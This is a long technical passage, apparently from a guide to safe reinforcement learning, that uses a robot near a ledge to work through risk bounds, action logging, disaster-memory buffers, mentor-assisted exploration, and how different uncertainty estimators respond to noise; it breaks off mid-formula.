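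A Bayesian robot with a uniform prior, which treats every fall rate as equally likely, does fairly well in this case. After n tries without a fall, its mean estimate of the risk is 1/(n + 2), and its 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For n = 50, the mean is 1/52 ≈ 1.9% and the upper bound is about 5.7%. At a 1.9% risk, the ledge is worth about −7.5 points, so the robot stays on the long route. This result depends heavily on the prior, and one that favoured low risks would give a lower estimate.

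An ensemble has no such protection if its members only fit the data. After training on 50 harmless outcomes, each member can estimate the risk as zero. If they all do, they all value the ledge at 10, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero and the robot takes the ledge. Builders often try to create disagreement by training each member on its own resample, meaning 50 outcomes drawn from the record with replacement. This can't help here, because no resample contains a fall. If the record held one fall, about 36% of resamples would miss it, and the members' risk estimates would spread around 2% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty is therefore higher after the robot's first fall than before it. One remedy is to use prior functions, which give each member different starting assumptions.

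Mutual information, the information expected from one more try, also falls quickly. Cohen and colleagues show that for a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tries. For the ledge, it falls from 0.193 nats (a unit of information) before any tries to 0.0081 after 50 safe ones. But the ledge is the better choice only if its risk is below 0.33%, and after those 50 tries the upper bound on its risk is still 5.7%, 17 times that threshold.

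Lowering the bound to 0.33% would take about 900 safe tries. With a 2.5% chance of a try at each step, the robot would need about 36,000 steps beside the ledge. If the true risk were 1%, it would fall an average of nine times in 900 tries. If only strong gusts cause falls, tries in calm weather don't count towards the 900.

### Dangerous sequences

Some harms require several steps. Suppose the robot falls only if it turns towards the ledge, speeds up and then brakes, and it prefers a different action at each step. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, random exploration produces this sequence with probability 0.025³, or about once in 64,000 attempts. Over that many attempts, the robot turns towards the ledge about 1,600 times on average, and speeds up after turning about 40 times. It would need about 192,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of completing the sequence at least once. If only one completed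 sequence in a hundred ends in a fall, the robot would need 6.4 million attempts per expected fall.

The counts show the gap only if the recorded state includes the robot's progress through the sequence. If the state includes speed and direction, an auditor can see that the robot has hardly ever braked in that situation. But if the danger depends on something missing from the state, such as the heat of the brakes, the auditor will count the dangerous braking action together with thousands of harmless ones.

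Raising ε to 0.2 makes the three-step sequence eight times as common, but it also disrupts everything else the robot is learning. Noise on continuous actions has a similar weakness, because independent disturbances mostly cancel out. If the noise moves the robot about 1 centimetre sideways at each step, the robot is typically 10 centimetres off course after 100 steps, whereas a steady push of the same size would move it a metre.

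### Proposed and executed actions

These counts are reliable only if the log records the actions the robot actually took. Slipping wheels, delays, safety filters and human operators can make the executed action differ from the one the policy proposed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if an agent's stored experience contains only the proposed actions, its value estimates are based on actions that never happened.

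For example, suppose the robot proposes the ledge 50 times, and its wheels slip back onto the path on 45 of them. A log of proposals shows 50 safe tries of the ledge, which gives an upper bound of 5.7% on the risk. But the robot has tried the ledge only five times, which gives an upper bound of 39%. A log of proposals is just as misleading when the robot proposes the path, slips onto the ledge and falls, because it counts the fall against the path instead of the ledge.

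Builders can measure this mismatch before training. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) describes a test that replays the same planned commands from matching starting states, delivering them zero to three steps late. The experimenters then measure how far the applied actions differ from the commands and how much the return changes over ten steps.

Safety filters cause a more systematic version of the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions then lead to the same safe action, so a value estimator trained on the proposed actions gives them all that safe action's value. In a simulated drone example, the proposals never became safe during 50 policy updates, because moving them towards safety did not change their estimated value. The usual remedy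 is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Without it, the robot could learn to assign a high value to proposing the ledge, and that value would be correct only while the filter is on.

These filters also change which actions the agent explores. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that replacing unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones makes the agent explore the boundary of the safe set disproportionately often. On the hillside, such a filter would turn random moves towards the ledge into moves along the edge of the path. The log would then contain many positions right beside the ledge but no attempts at the ledge itself.

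Krasowski and colleagues describe training on the proposed action, on the proposed action with a penalty, on the executed action, or on both the penalized proposal and the executed action. They expect proposed actions to suit *on-policy* methods, which learn from the current policy's own choices, and executed actions to suit *off-policy* methods, which can learn from actions chosen in other ways. If the log records both actions, the builder can train on either.

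Even a perfect record of executed actions leaves another source of error. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent heading for gold can drink whisky on the way, which makes its later actions mostly random. In a smaller version built for *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), drinking replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones. According to the 2017 paper, Q-learning, a common off-policy method, handles this badly because it learns the best policy on the assumption that the agent can follow it, so the whisky looks harmless. Similarly, if exploration sends the robot over an edge on 2.5% of steps, the robot has a 60% chance of surviving a 20-step walk beside that edge. Q-learning still values the walk as if the robot will always follow its preferred actions.

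### How a successful agent loses its examples of disaster

An agent usually trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. If the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps and the robot last fell at step 200,000, then by step 300,000 the buffer contains no falls. Any ensemble trained on it is again learning only from harmless outcomes. Keeping every step only partly solves this, because if ten of a million stored steps are falls, only about one in 3,100 random training batches of 32 steps contains a fall.

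Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated the result in a simple game. A player moves left or right on a hill, with some random noise, and earns more reward higher up but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, soon learned to avoid the fall. With further training, it drifted into always moving right and started falling again. They argue that a larger penalty for disasters wouldn't solve this, because the penalty has no effect once the disasters have left the buffer.

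Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a disaster will follow within a few steps. They kept the states leading up to each disaster in a separate danger buffer, drew half of the fear model's training examples from it, and subtracted the predicted danger from the agent's value estimates. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, a five-step warning sometimes came too late to help, so they used 20 steps. In the Atari game *Asteroids*, the agents had fewer disasters, but in *Seaquest* they scored more points with about the same rate of disasters. Replaying disasters more often did no better alone than the ordinary method, so labelling the states that lead up to a disaster seems to matter as well as storing them.

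Later researchers have kept the separate memory. Ju and colleagues give the same reason, that unsafe events become rarer as the policy improves, and draw a fixed share of every training batch from an unsafe buffer. Their simulated robot handled disturbed actions, pushes and uneven ground better than two comparison systems did. The design also included a new safety predictor and a filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the buffer contributed.

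In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) showed an agent a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour and penalized it for behaving similarly, so it did not need to experience disasters itself. The agent learned to avoid deadly states in a simulated pavement scene. This method suits hazards that someone can illustrate in advance, but gives little protection against those nobody has thought of.

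A danger buffer also distorts the apparent risk. If 1% of all states lead to disaster but half the training examples do, a well-trained fear model will give a state of average risk a score of 50%. The score is useful as an alarm, but a builder who needs the real probability has to correct it using the original proportions.

### How much exploration is too much

An agent that explores only when it expects to benefit can remain ignorant forever. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives half a point. The other gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and a full point from then on. At the beginning, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth less than 0.46, so it stops trying. If the action starts giving points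 at step 101, the agent never finds out.

They also prove that unlimited exploration has a worse outcome. Their theorem covers *asymptotically optimal* agents, whose performance in any computable environment eventually approaches the best still possible from wherever they have ended up. If no course of action in the real environment gives nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction, which they call being incapacitated.

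The proof starts from the fact that, however many times an agent has tried a course of action, some possible environment fits everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it keeps retrying everything whenever it gets the chance. If each try of a deadly action carries at least some fixed risk of death, the chance of surviving k tries shrinks towards zero as k grows. With a 1% risk per try, the chance of survival falls below 1% after 459 tries.

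The theorem doesn't apply to most practical agents, because they don't meet this standard of optimality. But ε-greedy exploration with a constant ε has the same outcome for a simpler reason. Every short sequence of actions has a fixed chance of occurring whenever the agent returns to the same place, so if it runs long enough, it will carry out the deadly ones. A designer can avoid this by shrinking ε quickly, but then the agent won't learn about rare dangers.

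The solution is to get the information from someone else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* explains why with a problem it calls "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no algorithm can tell which is which. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control goes to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that deduct 30 points every step forever. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and outscored both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. It explores safely, but it can still walk into a trap if it generalizes badly while acting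 on its own.

Asking for help has limits too. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general an algorithm must either consult the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in a setting without catastrophes. The later paper extends the positive result to agents that also have to earn reward, but learning can be very slow. If the state has n dimensions, the bound on total lost reward over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 3, halving the bound on average loss per step takes 256 times as many steps.

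### What to log during training

The calculations above need information that an ordinary log of states, actions and rewards may leave out.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The policy's proposal, the command after random exploration, and the executed action | Count real tries of each action |
| The cause of any change, such as a random draw, filter, slip or operator | Find out who or what produced a safe outcome |
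| ε or the size of the noise, and the probability of the chosen action | Calculate how often exploration should have produced a given action or sequence |
| The order and time of each step, including delays | Count completed sequences |
| Every accident and the steps before it, kept permanently, with the total number of steps | Preserve examples of disaster and recover their true frequency |

When a human takes over during a run, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends keeping the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed parts separate and recording what triggered the takeover. A run can end successfully without having been autonomous throughout. If an operator steered the robot away from the ledge in 45 of its 50 tries, those 45 tries are little evidence of whether it would have crossed safely alone.

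For each dangerous action or sequence with no recorded harm, the auditor can count the completed tries, n, and compare the agent's estimate of the risk with the upper bound 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). If the agent has never completed a sequence, n is zero and the upper bound is 95%, however many times the agent has tried the individual steps.

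## Choose an uncertainty estimator and learn how noise changes it

An auditor with a good log can count how many times an action was tried and bound its risk. But the agent acts on the uncertainty its estimator computes from that log, and the same gusty weather can raise one estimator's result and lower another's.

To see the differences in a small test case, suppose the robot has to learn only the ledge's average cost, starting from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. It tries the ledge ten times, and each result equals the true average plus noise of variance σ². If the noise is normal, the correct posterior variance is σ²/(10 + σ²), which is 0.091 for σ² = 1, 0.5 for σ² = 10 and 0.909 for σ² = 100. A sound uncertainty estimate should rise in the same way as the noise grows.

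### Ensembles with and without resampling

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The agent runs every network on a proposed action and measures how much their predictions differ. All of the disagreement comes from randomness in training, because the networks share the same data.

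For a bootstrapped ensemble, the builder also gives each member its own resample of the records, or a random weight for each record. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) chose random weights so that each network would still see every record. They proved that the resulting estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow, if the model can represent the truth and some technical conditions hold.

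Jain and Bates then split the estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to training randomness, using three image tasks and one task of sorting news articles. The resampling part averaged between 0.21 and 0.55 times the training part. Ordinary deep ensembles, which do no resampling, recovered 83% to 94% of the training part. They conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger part, and suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would.

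That advice could mislead someone building a cautious agent. Averaging more networks makes a prediction less arbitrary, but it adds no data about a ledge the robot has tried only twice. Jain and Bates also warn that the theoretical link to Bayesian inference weakens when data are scarce, as they are for any action the agent avoids.

How noise changes an ensemble depends on the *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting every accident in its data. In the test case, suppose each member chooses the cost θ that minimises

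Σ(y − θ)² + λθ²,

where y runs over the ten results and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answer is Σy/(10 + λ). Without resampling, every member reaches this same answer, so they never disagree, whatever the noise. (Real networks keep some differences, because training can end in different places.) With resampling, the expected variance among members is 9σ²/(10 + λ)².

If λ stays at 1, this variance grows in proportion to the noise, from 0.074 at σ² = 1 to 7.4 at σ² = 100, because the resampled noisy targets make the members' predictions differ more. At σ² = 100, it is more than seven times the variance the robot started with. A penalty this weak would make the agent too cautious.

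But builders usually strengthen the penalty when data get noisier, with good reason. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) gives the Bayesian setting as the noise variance divided by the prior variance. In the test case, λ is then σ², and the members' variance is 9σ²/(10 + σ²)². This is 0.074 at σ² = 1, 0.225 at σ² = 10, and 0.074 again at σ² = 100. The ensemble's variance is therefore the same for the quietest and the noisiest data, although the correct variance has grown tenfold, because the stronger penalty has pulled every member towards zero. In a neural network, it pulls whole functions towards the same smooth curve, which covers the ledge even if the robot has never been there.

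Stopping training early has a similar effect. Builders often stop when the error on held-out data stops improving, which tends to happen sooner with noisy targets. Suppose each pass through the data closes 10% of the gap between a member's prediction and the average of its own resampled results. The member closes 99.5% of the gap after 50 passes but only 41% after five, so stopping at five leaves the variance from resampling at 17% of its full size. The members also keep 59% of any difference in their starting predictions, so they will still disagree if they started far apart, but not if they all started near zero.

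The penalty, the number of passes and the spread of the starting predictions can all change the estimate even when what the robot has tried stays the same. A builder who compares calm and gusty training runs should record all three and repeat the comparison with them held fixed.

### Random prior functions

Resampling didn't help the ensemble that had seen only safe tries of the ledge, because all its records were alike. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows the same problem with eleven points on a line. The rightmost point had the value 5 and the rest were zero. Networks that differed only in their starting weights agreed almost everywhere, even far outside the data. Bootstrapped networks disagreed beyond the right end, because some resamples gave the 5 more weight than others, but they all predicted zero beyond the left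 end. An ensemble trained only on harmless records can likewise predict no harm in places the robot has never been.

The remedy is to give every member its own random opinion before it sees any data:

1. Give each member a second network with random weights, and freeze it.
2. Resample the member's data, or add random noise to its targets.
3. Train the first network so that the sum of the two outputs fits those data.
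4. Use the sum as the member's prediction, and the spread of the sums as the uncertainty.

Where there are plenty of records, the trained network learns to cancel the frozen one, so the members agree. Where records are sparse, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the members can disagree. For linear models with normal noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure samples from the exact posterior. In the test case with λ = σ², adding noise of variance σ² to each target contributes 10σ²/(10 + σ²)² to the variance, and the random priors contribute σ⁴/(10 + σ²)². These sum to σ²/(10 + σ²), the correct posterior variance at any noise level.

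Pearce and colleagues use a similar method called *anchored ensembling*, in which each member's penalty pulls its weights towards a separate random anchor instead of towards zero. More noise still strengthens the pull, but the members now move apart. Pearce and colleagues proved that the resulting variance is generally too low, except for parameters that the data don't affect, where it is exact. An anchored ensemble's uncertainty estimates are therefore most reliable for actions the robot has never tried.

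| Variance after ten tries | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 | σ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Same data, shared penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled, λ fixed at 1 | 0.074 | 0.744 | 7.438 |
| Resampled, λ = σ² | 0.074 | 0.225 | 0.074 |
| Anchored, no resampling | 0.008 | 0.250 | 0.826 |
| Noisy targets and random priors | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |

Random priors don't protect against a rare danger in an action that the robot has tried many times. The earlier ledge has a 1% risk of a fall and is worth only 0.9 points on average. Suppose the frozen functions give it values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 50, and the robot then completes 50 safe tries worth 10 points each. With λ = 1, the members' average is 500/51 ≈ 9.8 and their spread is 50/51 ≈ 0.98. If the uncertainty penalty equals one standard deviation, the ledge scores 8.8 and the long route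 scores 7, so the robot takes the ledge. Adding noise to the targets would help only if the builder made the noise large enough to allow for falls that the robot hasn't seen.

The priors can also fail for an untried action. If the frozen network gives almost the same output for the ledge as for neighbouring actions, then when the trained network learns to cancel the prior for those actions, it also cancels it for the ledge. The frozen network therefore needs the action as an input, or a separate output for each action, and its outputs have to vary enough between actions. They also need a suitable scale. In a task where the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, Osband and colleagues found that agents with small-scale priors soon learned to stay still, while large-scale priors took longer to wear off.

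The main evidence for random priors comes from exploration. In a grid where only one long sequence of moves earns a reward, agents with random priors solved problems with up to 60 steps, and learning time grew roughly as the cube of the length. Bootstrapped agents without priors did not match this performance. Because these agents were seeking out the unknown, the result shows that disagreement persists where data are missing, but not that it is the right size for an uncertainty penalty.

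### Dropout

Dropout became popular because it requires only one network, while an ensemble requires several. During training, the software switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed continuing to switch units off at random after training. The agent runs the same input through the network many times, takes the average output as its prediction, and uses the variance of the outputs to estimate uncertainty about the model. It adds a constant to that variance to represent noise. Gal and Ghahramani derived the method as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to functions.

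Osband and colleagues proved a lemma against this reading. It shows that duplicating every record in the dataset does not change the dropout spread. Training minimises the average loss over the records plus a penalty. Duplication leaves that average the same, so the best weights and the spread don't change either.

Although Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived, and literal copies contain no new information, the training procedure treats new tries that gave the same results just like copies. A robot with two tries of the ledge in 10,002 steps would get the same spread as one with 2,000 tries in about ten million steps, if the mix of results were the same. A measure of knowledge must give these robots different values. The lemma assumes a fixed dropout rate and penalty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian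 Neural Networks* that the Bayesian derivation calls for a weaker penalty as the data grow, so a builder who never adjusts the penalty is not following that derivation.

Osband and colleagues also analysed a network that estimates a single average with d units, each switched on with probability p. The spread divided by the prediction is √((1 − p)/(dp)), regardless of the data. With 100 units and p = 0.85, this is about 4.2%. If the network values a ledge at 10, the spread is 0.42 whether the agent has tried the ledge twice or two million times. Noise therefore changes the spread only if it changes the average result, and noise that pulls the average towards zero shrinks the spread.

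Tests from late 2025 also found that dropout is a poor guide to where data is missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, leaving a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled directly both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout spread stayed nearly flat. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the dropout spread by similar amounts everywhere. In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 training points around an empty circle, the dropout spread remained constant across the circle, even though the prediction errors inside were large.

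Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave the uncertainty a more sensible shape, with higher values in the gap. That removes dropout's main attraction, because the builder is back to training an ensemble. Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting the method would take more experiments. But the lemma is reason enough to keep dropout out of a safety rule that depends on how often the agent has tried an action.

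### A rare action between common ones

A gap in the middle of the data matters especially for cautious agents, because a dangerous action often lies between two ordinary ones. Suppose the robot's steering runs from −1 to 1. The robot often uses both ends of the range, but a setting near 0 takes it onto the ledge.

A *variational Bayesian network* stores a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value. The builder chooses a prior for the weights, then trains the means and variances to fit the data without moving too far from the prior. To estimate uncertainty, the agent draws several sets of weights and compares their predictions. The common *mean-field* version treats all the weights as independent. If the builder assumes a higher noise level in the model, the data influence the weights less, so the weights stay closer to the prior and the uncertainty estimate rises, as it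 should.

The trouble lies between the data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that mean-field networks did well on standard benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on test points between separated groups of observations. Foong and colleagues then proved a limit for networks with one hidden layer of the common ReLU type. Between two points p and q, and subject to conditions on where they lie relative to the origin, the variance at a point r satisfies

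Var(r) ≤ Var(p) + Var(q).

For dropout in the hidden layer, the ceiling is the larger of the two variances.

The steering example meets the conditions. If the variance is 0.01 at each end of the steering range, it can be at most 0.02 for the ledge. Gusts may then scatter the robot across the slope while it keeps using its ordinary steering. If the extra records lower the variance at each end to 0.001, the maximum for the ledge drops to 0.002, even though the robot has never tried the ledge. Environmental noise then makes the agent overconfident through its estimator alone, despite that estimator taking the action as an input.

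The proof uses the fact that, for fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of squared unit outputs. Each squared output is a convex (upward-bending) curve, and adding convex curves can't produce a hump in the middle. Correlations between weights could produce one, but the mean-field approximation excludes them. Foong and colleagues found the expected hump when they used near-exact sampling or a Gaussian process, so its absence is due to the approximation rather than to Bayesian networks as such.

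Researchers disagree about whether deeper networks solve the problem. Foong and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough to represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but in their experiments, training didn't find accurate ones. Between the groups of data, mean-field and dropout networks were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in standard deviation, and adding layers didn't fix this. Even when training started from a solution whose uncertainty correctly rose between the groups, that rise disappeared.

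*Liberty or Depth* (2020) is more optimistic about the same theorem and shows uncertainty in the gap increasing with depth. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the demonstration with three layers of 100 units and finds that network clearly less certain in the gap than a one-layer network, though still more confident than near-exact sampling. The experiments covered a range of settings for the balance between prior and data, so part of the disagreement may come from tuning. A builder can't assume that a deep network avoids the problem.

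An agent that uses a poor uncertainty estimate to decide what to learn next can do much worse than one that chooses at random. Foong and colleagues started several models with five examples from a dataset on ship engines, then added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest estimated uncertainty. With a Gaussian process, the error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the examples were chosen at random. With a one-layer mean-field network, random choices gave an error of 0.15, but choosing by uncertainty gave 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average. This method never chose examples from many of the groups that lay between other groups in the data. A robot that used such a network to decide when to ask for help might never ask about the ledge.

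### Networks that predict their own noise

Many agents use networks with two outputs, a predicted average μ and a predicted noise variance s². The builder trains both on the *negative log-likelihood*, which for normal noise is, apart from a constant,

½ log s² + (y − μ)²/(2s²).

Because of the second term, a network can lower its loss on a badly predicted result by predicting more noise there. The correction to the predicted average, μ, is proportional to (μ − y)/s², so predicting more noise also makes that correction smaller. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 on the open slope and 1 on the ledge, the same error produces a correction 100 times as large on the slope as on the ledge.

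*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of this, using a simple sine curve with almost no noise. After ten million updates with the standard loss, the network still fitted only part of the curve and treated the rest as noise. A network trained on ordinary squared error fitted the whole curve in 100,000 updates. In a task of predicting how an object slides, the standard loss effectively ignored a fraction of the records, which were the most important ones because they captured physical interactions.

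Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each record's loss by s^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when updating the network. The update to μ is then proportional to (μ − y)/s^(2−2β). With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 μ trains as it would on squared error. With β = 0.5, the slope in the example above counts ten rather than 100 times as much as the ledge. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point. It reduced the test error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 in the sliding task and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 in a simulated robot-arm task.

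Giving less weight to noisy records is right when the noise is real. Seitzer and colleagues accept that no single loss suits every task, and methods based on a heavier-tailed distribution gave better likelihoods than theirs in several tests. But if every member of an ensemble mistakenly predicts high noise on the ledge and the same smooth average through it, the members disagree little, and a cautious agent treats a hazard it could have learned about as random. This consequence for ensembles is an inference, since the published tests measured accuracy and likelihood. A builder can check for this problem by listing the records with the highest predicted noise and seeing whether they come from hard but predictable situations, such as the first moment of a slip.

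### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. To predict falls, it outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution over the probability of a fall. The builder trains the network on a loss averaged over that distribution, usually with a term that favours a flat distribution. The agent then uses a + b to measure the amount of evidence, or the width of the distribution to measure epistemic uncertainty.

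This "amount of evidence" need not depend on how much evidence there is. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several popular training losses aim for. With two outcomes and a uniform prior, the ideal output is

a = 1 + νq and b = 1 + ν(1 − q),

where q is the rate of falls and ν is a constant that the builder sets through the loss. The number of records doesn't appear.

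Suppose ν = 100 and the robot has made two safe tries of the ledge. If the network fits the ledge separately, a = 1 and b = 101, and the standard deviation of the estimated risk is about 1 percentage point. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would report 19 points. After 2,000 safe tries, the network's standard deviation would still be about 1 point, which by then is far too large. Noise changes the standard deviation without changing the evidence. If the fall rate goes from 1% to 50%, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 4.9 points, while a + b stays at 102.

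Evidential networks do well in many published comparisons, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the networks acting as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) adds that such comparisons only require ranking inputs correctly from less to more uncertain, and concludes that the uncertainty estimates themselves do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. An uncertainty penalty or a veto threshold depends on the size of the estimate, so a good ranking isn't enough.

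More recent work treats the method as a rule of thumb. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies it to users' clicks, cites proofs that the basic losses favour a distribution concentrated on a single point, which means no epistemic uncertainty. To prevent this, the paper adds a term that rewards spread and stops training early. The reported uncertainty then depends partly on when training stops, which noise can change. Shen and colleagues propose a sounder fix, which is to train a bootstrapped ensemble first and then train one evidential network to copy its spread. The copy takes little compute to run, but it misses the same risks as the ensemble, including those missed because the ensemble's members agree on harmless data.

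### Estimates for action values

A reinforcement-learning agent has to estimate the whole return that follows an action, as well as the next result. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) separates the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about that return. Each network predicts a set of *quantiles*, which are cut-off points such as the value that the return will fall below 10% of the time. The epistemic estimate is the variance of each quantile across plausible networks, averaged over the quantiles. For the aleatoric estimate, the agent averages each quantile across the networks and takes the variance of those averages. The two estimates add up to the total variance.

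To save computation, the method uses only two networks, A and B, trained with random anchors. The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between matching quantiles, and the aleatoric estimate is the covariance between the two networks' quantiles. Suppose A predicts quantiles of 4, 8 and 12 for an action and B predicts 6, 10 and 14. The epistemic estimate is 2 and the aleatoric estimate is 10.7. If stronger wind widens the predictions to 0, 8 and 16 for A and 2, 10 and 18 for B, the aleatoric estimate rises to 42.7 and the epistemic estimate stays at 2.

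This separation depends on how accurate the networks are. Clements and colleagues warn that if both networks overestimate all their quantiles, the epistemic estimate will probably be too low. The quantiles can also miss rare disasters. With 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest marks the worst 2% of returns. A fall that happens once in a hundred tries lies below it, so both estimates would miss the fall even if the two networks were perfectly trained. Capturing it would take at least 100 quantiles and enough data to fit the lowest one.

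Disagreement between networks can also disappear when they learn from later estimates. Agents usually update the value of one state from their own estimate for the next state. Reinforcement-learning researchers also call this *bootstrapping*, but it doesn't involve resampling. Suppose a certain step always takes the robot to the start of the ledge and earns no reward. Network A estimates the value of the start of the ledge at 10, and network B estimates it at −10. If both train on the average of their estimates, they learn a value of 0 for the step before, and with enough visits their disagreement there vanishes, so the robot gets no warning as it approaches the ledge.

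Clements and colleagues train on averages across networks and report that this works well in practice. Osband and colleagues instead give each member its own target, so A passes back 10 and B passes back −10. They also proved that a common form of variational training has the same flaw as averaging. If the agent uses squared error to fit a value distribution to an independent, uncertain target, the fitted distribution ends up with zero variance.

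Separate targets keep the disagreement, but noise can still shrink it. Suppose gusts put the robot on the ledge one time in ten, and otherwise it stays on a path worth 7. The two networks then value the earlier step at 7.3 and 5.3, a gap of 2 compared with 20 at the ledge. The smaller gap is correct for the average return, because the robot will probably never reach the ledge. But a veto that checks only the current step might let the robot continue, so the agent should also check the uncertain states it could reach.

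In the Atari game *Breakout*, Clements and colleagues' epistemic estimate rose sharply when the agent nearly missed the ball and when a display fault hid it. The estimate evidently reacts to unusual scenes, but these results don't show whether it stays high for a rare action in a familiar scene, which matters more for the ledge.

### Matching the estimator to the agent

For an agent whose safety depends on the uncertainty estimate, a resampled ensemble with random priors is the best starting point among these methods. Each member should take the action into account and train on its own targets. If the members also predict noise, β-NLL with β = 0.5 is a sensible default. An ensemble requires several networks instead of one, although Osband and colleagues found that the benefit of adding members levelled off fairly early. The count of real tries is still necessary, because every method below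 can become confident after a run of luck.

| Estimator | Effect of noise on the epistemic estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, same data | Little change, or a fall | A stronger penalty pulls members to one smooth function |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Rises, sometimes too far | The penalty and training time stay fixed |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Rises, then falls | The builder strengthens the penalty as noise grows |
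| Random priors or anchors | Rises | Priors differ between actions and the penalty matches the noise |
| Dropout | No change in the simplest network; a similar rise everywhere in tests | The average result stays the same |
| Mean-field variational network | Rises | The builder raises the assumed noise and the data stay the same |
| Mean-field variational network | Can fall for an untried action | Noise adds records on both sides of the gap, especially with one hidden layer |
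| Ensemble that predicts its own noise | Can fall | All members treat a poor fit as noise |
| Evidential network, by width | Rises as outcomes approach fifty-fifty | The loss settings stay fixed, whatever the number of tries |
| Evidential network, by a + b | No change | Training reaches the ideal output |
| Two quantile networks | No change | Noise widens both sets of quantiles equally |
| Value networks with averaged targets | Disagreement about later states disappears, with or without noise | The agent visits the earlier state often |
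| Value networks with separate targets | Falls at earlier states | Noise makes the uncertain state less likely to follow |

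## Separate noise from ignorance, and know where the formulas fail

An ensemble or a posterior gives the agent many predictions for the same action. Most agents use one of two formulas to reduce these predictions to one number for noise and one for ignorance. Both formulas are mathematically sound, but with the more popular one, the number for ignorance can fall when the environment gets noisier, even if the agent's beliefs are exactly right for its data.

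### Two ways to split the total

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If outcome k has probability p_k, the entropy is H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first decomposition is

H(y) = E_θ[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ).

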